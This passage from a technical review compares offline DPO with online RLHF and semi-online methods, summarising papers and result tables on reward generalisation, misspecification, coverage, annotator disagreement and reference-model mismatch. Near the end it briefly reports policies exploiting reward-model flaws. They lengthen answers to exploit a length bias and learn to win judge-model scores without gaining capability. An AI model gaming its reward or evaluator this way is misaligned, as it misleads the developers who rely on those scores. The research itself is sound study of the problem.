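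The two measures can disagree because the implicit reward measures only changes since the start of training. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training lowers them to −125 and −110. The log-ratios are −5 and −10, so the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. The policy is still about three million times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. To reverse the original order, the difference between the log-ratios must exceed 20. At that difference, the DPO loss on the pair with β = 0.1 has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, while IPO's target difference at the same β is only 5. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses such rankings in practice.

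They also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a model was close to its reference model, but tended to move in opposite directions once it had drifted too far. This fits Google DeepMind's results, since the fixed pairs are informative about the policy's outputs only while it still generates similar text.

### Why a separate reward model judges new text better

In online training, the proxy has to evaluate responses that did not exist when it was trained. A policy trained offline relies instead on its own implicit reward to extend the dataset's preferences to new text, and several experiments suggest that this reward generalises less well than the proxy.

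In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO policies and separate reward models on the same preference data. They tested both on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table gives the percentage of pairs each classified correctly, for four of their nine combinations of model and data. "Anthropic" is the dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

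| Model and training data | DPO, same dataset | Reward model, same dataset | DPO, other datasets | Reward model, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Anthropic | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-7B, Anthropic | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward each led in four of the nine combinations and tied in the ninth. On other datasets, the separate reward model had the higher average accuracy in all nine, by 1 to 5 points. DPO's implicit reward was still more accurate on some individual datasets. For example, it led by about one point on UltraFeedback when Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena data.

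A modest difference in reward accuracy noticeably affected later training. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma-2B model after DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval, and gave it two more rounds of DPO on newly sampled responses. The win rate reached 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the new responses, but only 11.1% when DPO's implicit reward did. The improvement therefore depended on how the new responses were labelled as well as on the sampling itself.

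Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to how the two rewards treat wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden vector for the whole response. If h stands for these vectors, and the language model that produces them stays fixed, one training step changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

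h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Two responses with the same meaning tend to have similar hidden vectors, so their rewards change in similar ways even if they share no words. The implicit reward is instead a sum over the probabilities of individual tokens, and raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of another at the same point in the response.

In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four sentences that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. The separate reward models and the implicit rewards both classified the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had in effect taught the opposite preference for the new wording.

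The effect was smaller on ordinary data. After training on UltraFeedback, separate reward models averaged 66.5% on paraphrased or translated test responses, compared with 60.2% for implicit rewards. They also led on the original test responses, by 75.2% to 64.6%. This gap is much wider than the one Lin and colleagues found on held-out data, so its size depends on the set-up. Implicit rewards are more sensitive to changes in wording, but they generalised better to mathematics and code, which were further from the training data in subject, scoring 72.0% against 62.1% for separate reward models.

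Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the policy must also learn to write good responses. They tested this on a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of unseen cases, slightly more than a separate reward model, even though the same policy never produced a correct route.

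These results plausibly explain part of the online advantage, because a separate model can evaluate the policy's new responses more reliably. They do not fully explain Tang and colleagues' experiment. The proxy in that experiment took both responses as input together, which may have made it more accurate than an ordinary reward model. The proxy also labelled the shuffled pairs, but these lost most of their value when used out of order.

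### Imitation, larger models and a simulated judge

The contrastive loss, which raises the probability of one response relative to another, might also cause the problem. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three tasks they report. On Chatbot Arena the two performed similarly, with offline training slightly better at high KL divergence.

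Shuffling the online data did almost no harm with this loss, however. Imitating a good response raises its probability whether or not the policy would have written it. IPO can instead lower the probability of both responses, which may be why the order mattered for IPO. Online data therefore seems to help imitation mostly because it contains better responses.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The best results improved with size, and the gap between online training and training on the original fixed data narrowed slowly. The gap narrowed much faster for training on shuffled online data, which came considerably closer to online training on two of the three tasks. For larger models, the order of the data may therefore matter less and its coverage may matter more. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and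 for fewer steps, so size was not the only change.

The experiment provides limited evidence about current systems because its largest policy had 11 billion parameters, all the models belonged to the older T5 family, and the evaluation prompts came from the training data. The simulated judge may also have helped online training. The proxy was a smaller T5 model trained to match a larger one's judgements, which may be easier than learning what people prefer. With a less accurate proxy, an online policy would have more errors to exploit.

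Later comparisons have confirmed the online advantage but questioned its cause. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found the advantage again using DPO with the same data and starting model, but it almost disappeared when the task was to write two-word summaries.

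## A three-response example in which DPO reverses a preference

The offline policies in Google DeepMind's experiment learned from finite data by gradient descent, so some of their failures could have come from too little data or imperfect optimisation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example that rules out both causes. In it, DPO has unlimited comparisons whose labels follow the true rewards, and it minimises its loss exactly, but it still makes the best response less likely and a worse one more likely.

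### One parameter and three responses

The example has no prompt and only three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Response 2 is therefore the best and response 3 the worst. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the three responses are proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1

At θ = 0, where training starts, all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ makes both more likely relative to response 3.

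The direction of training depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The Bradley-Terry model turns the true rewards into preference probabilities: response 1 beats response 3 in 73.1% of comparisons, response 2 beats response 3 in 88.1%, and response 1 beats response 2 in 26.9%. The policy initially predicts 50% for each pair. Each pair then pulls on θ with a strength equal to its number of comparisons n, times the error in the prediction, times the rate at which θ changes the implicit reward gap. In units of β, the pulls are:

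- Responses 1 and 3: n13 × (0.731 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.231 n13
- Responses 2 and 3: n23 × (0.881 − 0.5) × (−1) = −0.381 n23
- Responses 1 and 2: n12 × (0.269 − 0.5) × 2 = −0.462 n12

Training raises θ if 0.231 n13 − 0.381 n23 − 0.462 n12 is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative. The loss is convex in θ, so its minimum lies in the same direction.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the preference reverses when comparisons between responses 1 and 3 greatly outnumber the others. Suppose n13 = 100, n23 = 20 and n12 = 10. The sum is 23.1 − 7.6 − 4.6 = 10.9, so θ rises, and the loss is lowest when βθ is about 0.27. The table shows the resulting policy for β = 1, next to the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with the true rewards.

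| | True reward | Start | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 42.8% | 9.1% |
| Response 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 24.7% | 66.4% |
| Response 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 32.5% | 24.5% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.42 |

DPO makes response 2, the best response, the least likely of the three. Most of the data correctly rank response 1 above response 3, but the policy can fit this ranking only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of response 2. This increases the loss on the other 30 comparisons, but the 100 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 outweigh them.

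A thousand times as much data in the same proportions would give the same policy. But with fewer than about 53 comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and the other counts unchanged, θ would fall and response 2 would gain. Equal counts for all three pairs would also move θ in the right direction.

This reversal goes further than likelihood displacement. When training to prefer "No" over "Never" made "No" less likely, "No" still gained probability relative to "Never". Here, response 2 becomes less likely relative to response 1, even though most direct comparisons between them in the data favour response 2.

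### Why RLHF moves the other way

The general theorem behind the example states that DPO chooses the policy that minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence is between the true preference probability and the one that the policy's implicit rewards predict, and its weight is the number of times that pair was compared. If some policy predicts every preference probability correctly, its sum is zero whatever the counts, and DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. If no such policy exists, the model is misspecified, and the counts determine which prediction errors remain.

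DPO's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that a policy can assign any probability to any response, but a real network with shared parameters cannot.

RLHF separates learning the rewards from changing the policy. A reward model can learn the values 2, 3 and 1 even though no setting of θ reproduces them as implicit rewards. Reinforcement learning then weights each response's reward by the policy's own probability of giving that response. At the start of training in the example, the effect of θ on the average reward is

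1/3 × (2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) + 1 × 0) = −1/3

Lowering θ therefore increases the average reward, and the comparison counts do not appear in the calculation. With an accurate reward model, the RLHF optimum cannot have a lower average reward than the starting policy, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and has no KL penalty.

The guarantee depends on the reward model. A reward model too limited to express the true rewards would also fit a compromise that depends on the comparison counts. One trained on only a few comparisons of an important pair could get that pair wrong.

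### AuxDPO: extra variables for rewards that the policy cannot express

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets may change only in ways that would leave RLHF's first step unaffected. In the three-response example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. With an offset of 1.5 for both and βθ = −0.5, the adjusted rewards are

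- Response 1: −0.5 + 1.5 = 1
- Response 2: 0.5 + 1.5 = 2
- Response 3: 0

These are the true rewards minus one, so they predict all three preferences exactly, and the counts no longer matter. At β = 1, the policy gives response 2 a probability of 51%. The average reward is 2.20, still below RLHF's 2.42, because the proof that the two methods agree applies only in the limit of large β, where the policy stays close to its starting point.

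The evidence for how much misspecification affects a large language model comes from experiments, not from the proofs. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also ranked chosen responses above rejected ones more often than DPO did in all 12 combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data.

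The experiments did not measure how far the true rewards were from any that the models could express, so these gains do not show that misspecification was the cause. A more direct test limited the rewards the policy could express by training only part of the network. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small set of added weights could change, as the theory predicts.

The theory fits full fine-tuning less well. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a large model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, they replaced the exact restriction with a penalty computed on each batch, which allows nonzero offsets. The gains may therefore have come partly from the flexibility of these extra variables.

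### Responses missing from the data

DPO can also fail when the policy is flexible enough to express the true rewards, because the data may not constrain all of its responses. *The Importance of Online Data* analyses this problem through coverage. Its strongest condition, global coverage, requires a finite number C such that no policy that training might return makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does:

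π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B with a probability of 50% each and never produces response C. People like A and B equally, and the dataset contains only comparisons between them. The table shows three policies with the same DPO loss.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
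| Policy 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.69 | infinite |
| Policy 3 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 | infinite |

DPO compares A only with B, so it does not penalise a policy for producing response C. RLHF's KL penalty, which is computed on responses sampled from the policy, would rule out the second and third policies.

The problem would remain even if the absolute rewards of A and B were known almost exactly. Suppose that both true rewards are zero, β is 0.1, and the implicit rewards are too low by 0.01. A and B then each keep e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of their original probability, and the other 9.5% goes to response C. *The Importance of Online Data* uses this construction to prove that, without global coverage, a policy whose implicit rewards are accurate on the data can still do infinitely badly on RLHF's objective.

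With global coverage, the theorem says that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C times the square root of the mean squared error in the implicit rewards. A language model usually gives every response some probability, so C is finite, but it can be too large for the bound to be useful. For example, if the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 50%, a policy that always gives that response makes it 2^100 times as likely.

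RLHF needs a weaker condition, called local coverage, which limits this ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If all of the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, RLHF's optimum is always within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. The local limit on the ratio is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller. Local coverage is still an assumption about the data, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have a very large ratio on a particular response.

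These results show that a bad policy can satisfy DPO's assumptions, but they don't show that training usually produces one. Gopalan and colleagues make this objection, and they also show that coverage alone is not enough. Their starting policy gives each response a probability of one third, so C is only 3, yet DPO still reverses the preference. The two theorems are compatible because the coverage bound assumes that the policy's implicit rewards are accurate, which is impossible for any policy in the three-response example.

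Shared parameters can also help DPO generalise correctly to responses missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* constructs a case in which the best response appears in no comparison, but its reward depends on features it shares with responses in the data. DPO then correctly raises the probability of the missing response and lowers the probability of every response in the dataset.

The proposed remedy, hybrid preference optimisation, trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but also samples new responses from the policy and applies a KL penalty to them. The new responses need no labels or reward model. The table compares the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

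| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The hybrid method improved both measures, which suggests that the lack of a penalty on new responses harmed DPO on this task. The effect was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, where DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% and the hybrid method to 30.7%. Full online RLHF still did better on summarisation, so *The Importance of Online Data* states that coverage may not explain all of online RLHF's advantage.

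### When annotators disagree

The three-response example assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling frequencies also matter when people want different things, even if the policy can express any set of rewards and the data are unlimited. In the paper's example, the annotators are split equally between groups A and B.

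| | Reward for group A | Reward for group B | Average reward | Wins against response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57.5% |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 52.0% |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | – |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. In direct comparisons it barely beats response 1, with 50.2% of the votes, because each group strongly favours a different response and a vote does not record how strong the preference is. Comparisons with response 3 favour response 1, which does better in them than response 2.

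With unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by their average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the dataset's distribution, a measure known in social choice theory as the Borda count. Suppose responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the dataset. With the same underlying preferences, DPO ranks response 2 first if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks response 1 first if response 3 makes up 4%. The switch happens at about 3.7%.

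The preference model causes the problem here, because a mixture of two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model generally does not follow that model. Shirali and colleagues say that similar problems affect RLHF, which fits a single reward model to the same pooled votes. Switching from DPO to RLHF would solve the problem in Gopalan and colleagues' example, but not this one.

Real opinions can produce the same sensitivity. Shirali and colleagues used answers from 5,101 people in a Pew Research Center survey about buying an electric car, and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed which answer ranked first by Borda count. They calculated this from the survey data and did not train a language model.

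Fixing this requires knowing who gave each label, because anonymous votes do not determine the average reward. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second label from the same annotator for each comparison. For the case where every group labels every pair, they construct a loss that finds the policy with the highest average reward after the usual KL penalty. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree, and they prove that no loss with the same guarantee can use the remaining pairs.

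### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Two papers from 2026 trace a further problem to the reference model. Both use the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses:

d = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

If d is negative, the policy is more likely to give the rejected response than the chosen one. DPO's loss depends on d − d_ref, where d_ref is the reference model's value of d. Chen and colleagues found that training rarely turns a negative d positive.

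*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls one consequence premature satisfaction. Suppose d_ref is −3 and training has raised d to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, but with β = 1 the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. At the more usual β of 0.1, it would have fallen only to 0.45. At that β, the weight can drop to 0.12 while the policy still favours the rejected response only if d_ref is below −20.

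Such values are plausible in real data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured a standard deviation of 46.7 in d_ref for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative d_ref even when the reference model had already undergone preference training, so a better reference model reduces the problem but does not remove it.

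A negative d_ref can result from response length, even if the reference model doesn't rank responses badly, because longer responses usually have lower total probabilities. If each additional token has a probability of 60%, 100 additional tokens lower a response's log-probability by about 51. Some of the pairs in the 45% may be there only because the chosen response is longer.

Yuan and colleagues propose replacing d_ref with zero whenever it is negative. In the example with β = 1, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. *The Importance of Online Data* uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method.

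With the same data, starting model and training settings, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen response a higher probability on 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO and 60.4% after Hybrid-DPO. Hybrid-DPO's responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. The paper's headline improvement of 41.2% over DPO also includes the effects of a stronger reference model and an extra margin in the loss. Removing both additions cut the full method's average advantage on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.9 points to 4.7, so the change to d_ref accounted for about half of that advantage.

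The change also removes a safeguard against wrong labels. If the label is wrong and the reference model rightly favours the rejected response, Hybrid-DPO pushes the policy towards the worse response more strongly than DPO does, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

Yang and colleagues make a broader claim, that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if RLHF's optimal policy prefers the chosen response in every pair. For a true reward difference Δr, that policy has

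d_opt = d_ref + Δr/β

The condition therefore fails when d_ref is at or below −Δr/β. With d_ref = −5, Δr = 0.2 and β = 0.1, d_opt is −3, so even the RLHF optimum makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Δr/β averaged 0.20, so whether a pair met the condition depended almost entirely on the sign of d_ref.

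The formula for d_opt shows that RLHF can keep the reference model's wrong ranking, but not that DPO and RLHF then disagree. If many annotators label the pair in the last example, about 55% prefer the chosen response, and DPO's loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.2, which corresponds to d = −3, the same value as for RLHF. The theorem by Gopalan and colleagues likewise implies that the two methods agree whenever the policy can express the true rewards, whatever the sign of d_opt.

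Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to DPO's loss, which keeps falling as d increases. The loss does this for a pair with a single label, where DPO has no finite optimum, but it does so equally when their condition holds. Their condition is better understood as a test of whether RLHF's optimum ranks the pair correctly.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), requires a larger implicit reward gap for each pair by subtracting a margin inside the DPO loss:

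γ · ( 1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected) )

A large enough γ provably makes the optimal policy prefer every chosen response. Used as written, the formula gives enormous margins for long responses, because 1/π_ref is 2^100 for a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 50% each. The gradient weight would then stay close to one on every pair, so a practical version has to rescale these probabilities.

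In the main experiment, CPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO, and its Arena-Hard win rate to 32.6%, compared with 28.9%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs with the original labels.

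| Share of data used to worsen the reference model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-controlled | CPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Under both CPO and DPO, training at first increased the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference model but still favoured the rejected response. The share then fell quickly under CPO, but many pairs remained in this state under DPO. This is good evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference model, at least for one eight-billion-parameter model.

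Yang and colleagues also tested replacing negative values of d_ref with zero, which gave a length-controlled win rate of only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. Both figures come from a different judge model, GPT-4.1, and the comparison did not include ordinary DPO. This result therefore does not contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding that the same change improves on DPO.

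## Replacing fixed responses with the model's own

Developers can keep a policy from training on responses it would no longer give by repeatedly replacing the dataset with its own recent ones. In iterative DPO, they do this for a few rounds, and a judge labels each new set of pairs. Online DPO samples new pairs at every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests "semi-online" schedules between offline and online training, each described by the number of updates between refreshes. That number is one for online training and infinite for offline training. Developers can also keep a fixed dataset and mix in a small share of on-policy pairs, such as 10% or 20%.

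Frequent sampling is expensive, and whether it helps depends on the model and on the fixed data it replaces.

### When the best responses are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that on-policy sampling matters most when the reference model rarely produces the best responses. To control how rare these were, they rewarded responses based on their length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the best responses were far from the reference model's usual output. In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset, which the reference model already produced often. They trained policies with PPO and varied how many responses each policy generated before it was updated on them. With larger batches, more of the updates used responses from an earlier version of the policy.

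Fresher responses gave better results in fewer updates when shorter responses were better, but made little difference when average length was best. The advantage of fresher responses was even larger when Tajwar and colleagues truncated most of the dataset's responses, so that the preference data no longer resembled the reference model's output. DPO followed the same pattern. With newly sampled pairs, it learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO on the tasks that rewarded short responses, but the two performed about equally well when average length was best.

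Length is an unusually easy reward to improve by sampling. Some of a model's responses are always a little shorter than others, so almost every batch contains a shorter response to prefer. Correctness may not improve so gradually. If only one in a thousand of a weak model's responses to a prompt is good, two samples include a good one about 0.2% of the time. In every other pair, the preference is between two bad responses.

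### When a model's own responses did worse

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* that some models learned more from fixed data than from their own responses. They gave three models two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, labelled both kinds of data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

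| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, always gained more from its own responses than from the fixed ones, and three times as much in the first round. Zephyr-7B at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the fixed ones. After one round on fixed data, the order reversed. A round on its own responses then added 12.5 points, while another round on fixed data added 3.0. Phi-2 did better on fixed data in all three comparisons, but its results are only suggestive, because a win rate of 5% on 805 prompts has a standard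 error of about 0.8 points.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely writes a response that the judge would rate highly, so it learns most from diverse data. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it can already write good responses and learns most from high-quality data. On this account, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the first throughout, and Zephyr-7B moved from the first to the second during its round on fixed data.

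To separate the qualities of the data from its source, they also trained Zephyr-7B on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr-7B, and better but less diverse than those in UltraFeedback.

| Zephyr-7B's starting point | UltraFeedback | Llama's responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | +12.7 | +5.4 | +5.6 |
| After a round on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +8.6 | +12.5 |

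Training Zephyr-7B on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses helped much less than training it on UltraFeedback at first, and much more later. Zephyr-7B wrote neither set of responses, so whether the data were on-policy can't fully explain the change. But in the second round, training on Zephyr-7B's own responses gave a result about four points higher than training on Llama's, even though Llama had the higher win rate at that point (24.6% against 20.8%). Response quality doesn't explain that difference, so closeness to the policy probably helped too. The evidence that diversity matters is weaker, because UltraFeedback differs from Llama's responses in many other ways, including how much the two responses in a pair contrast.

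### Measuring which stage a model is in

Sun and colleagues propose a test to choose between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, it takes two responses from the model and two from the fixed dataset, and a judge compares each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. The boundary score is the share of these comparisons that the model's responses win. The model should train on its own responses if the score is above 0.5 and on the fixed ones if it is below.

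The score is based on whether the model or the dataset better approximates an ideal distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to e^reward. A good approximation should give the higher probability to whichever of two responses the judge prefers. Sun and colleagues assume that the model and the dataset's source each give higher probability to their own responses than to the other's, so each one's agreement with the judge equals its win rate, meaning how often the judge prefers its response.

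| Starting point for the next round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| After fixed data | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| After own responses | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The boundary score correctly predicted the better data in eight of these nine cases. The exception was Zephyr-7B after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 indicated that it should train on its own responses again, but these added only 5.5 points, while fixed data added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the model's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with the dataset's after a correction for length. This corrected win rate would have predicted the right choice, so the boundary score may have been too high because its judge preferred long answers.

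Two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, scored below 0.5 throughout and always did better on fixed data than on their own responses, though sometimes both made the model worse. Pythia-6.9B's win rate fell from 1.8% to 1.3% after a round on fixed data and to 1.0% after a round on its own responses. The score also failed to predict a collapse when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another loss that compares two responses. After a round on fixed data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a score of 0.66, yet training on its own responses cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

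Sun and colleagues point out that the same model can be in different stages for different datasets or judges. Their rule amounts to training on whichever source currently produces the responses the judge prefers.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Tajwar and colleagues, whose argument implies that models with few good responses need fresh samples most. In their main tests, they compared fresh samples with older ones from the same policy. UltraFeedback contains responses from other models, including much stronger ones such as GPT-4. A weak model may learn more from the stronger models' responses than from its own fresh samples, even though its fresh samples are more useful than its older ones.

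### How often the responses need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of ageing responses more directly, because even their offline data came from the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled responses once for offline DPO and repeatedly for the other schedules.

They used two kinds of task. For mathematics problems from the NuminaMath dataset, a program checked each final answer, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. For 1,000 user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, a reward model scored several responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks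 judged by GPT-4o.

| Responses refreshed | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
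| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Every update (GRPO) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model everywhere, but every schedule with refreshes did better. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates (6,400 problems, at 64 per update) worked as well as refreshing at every update. This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that light shuffling of online data did little harm. On chat, refreshing every 10 updates nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but was seven points behind on Arena-Hard. Chat training was unstable with refreshes every 100 updates. With only 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, the policy would have trained on each set of responses about three times before getting new ones.

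The schedules differed in more than the age of the responses. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, or about 48 passes over the prompts. Offline DPO reused the same pairs on each pass, while the other schedules kept generating new ones, so some of their advantage may come from more distinct data. In the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also refreshed the reference model along with the responses, but kept it fixed for offline DPO.

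Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the mathematics runs with refreshes. The chosen responses' log-probabilities did not fall much, and adding an SFT term to the loss did not help. Razin and colleagues had seen large falls when they trained on refusal pairs sampled once from the model. Fresh sampling may explain the difference, but so may the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions in the mathematics pairs. Most of the refusal pairs had no comparable contrast.

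### What fresh sampling costs

Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 processors for training and another 8 to run the models that generated and scored responses. Refreshing the generating model less often makes the work easier to organise, though it does not reduce the number of responses needed. The model stays the same between refreshes, so it can generate all the responses for that interval in parallel while training continues.

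Online training also gives the policy many chances to exploit flaws in the reward model. The reward model used for the chat task scored long answers higher, and the policy's answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores for answer length when choosing which version of the policy to keep.

Online DPO on chat alone caused a larger problem outside the chat benchmarks, lowering accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The eight-billion-parameter model now had a win rate of 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, far above the 43.5% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 67.2% on MATH500. The policy had become very good at producing responses that judge models score highly, but not more capable in general. Training on chat and maths together raised both scores well above the starting model's, to 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

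Checking answers by program is harder to exploit, but in the mathematics runs, online DPO could still make solutions too short to be useful if the reference model stayed fixed. The model's shorter solutions were more likely to be correct at the start of training, so online DPO could push the policy towards ever shorter ones.

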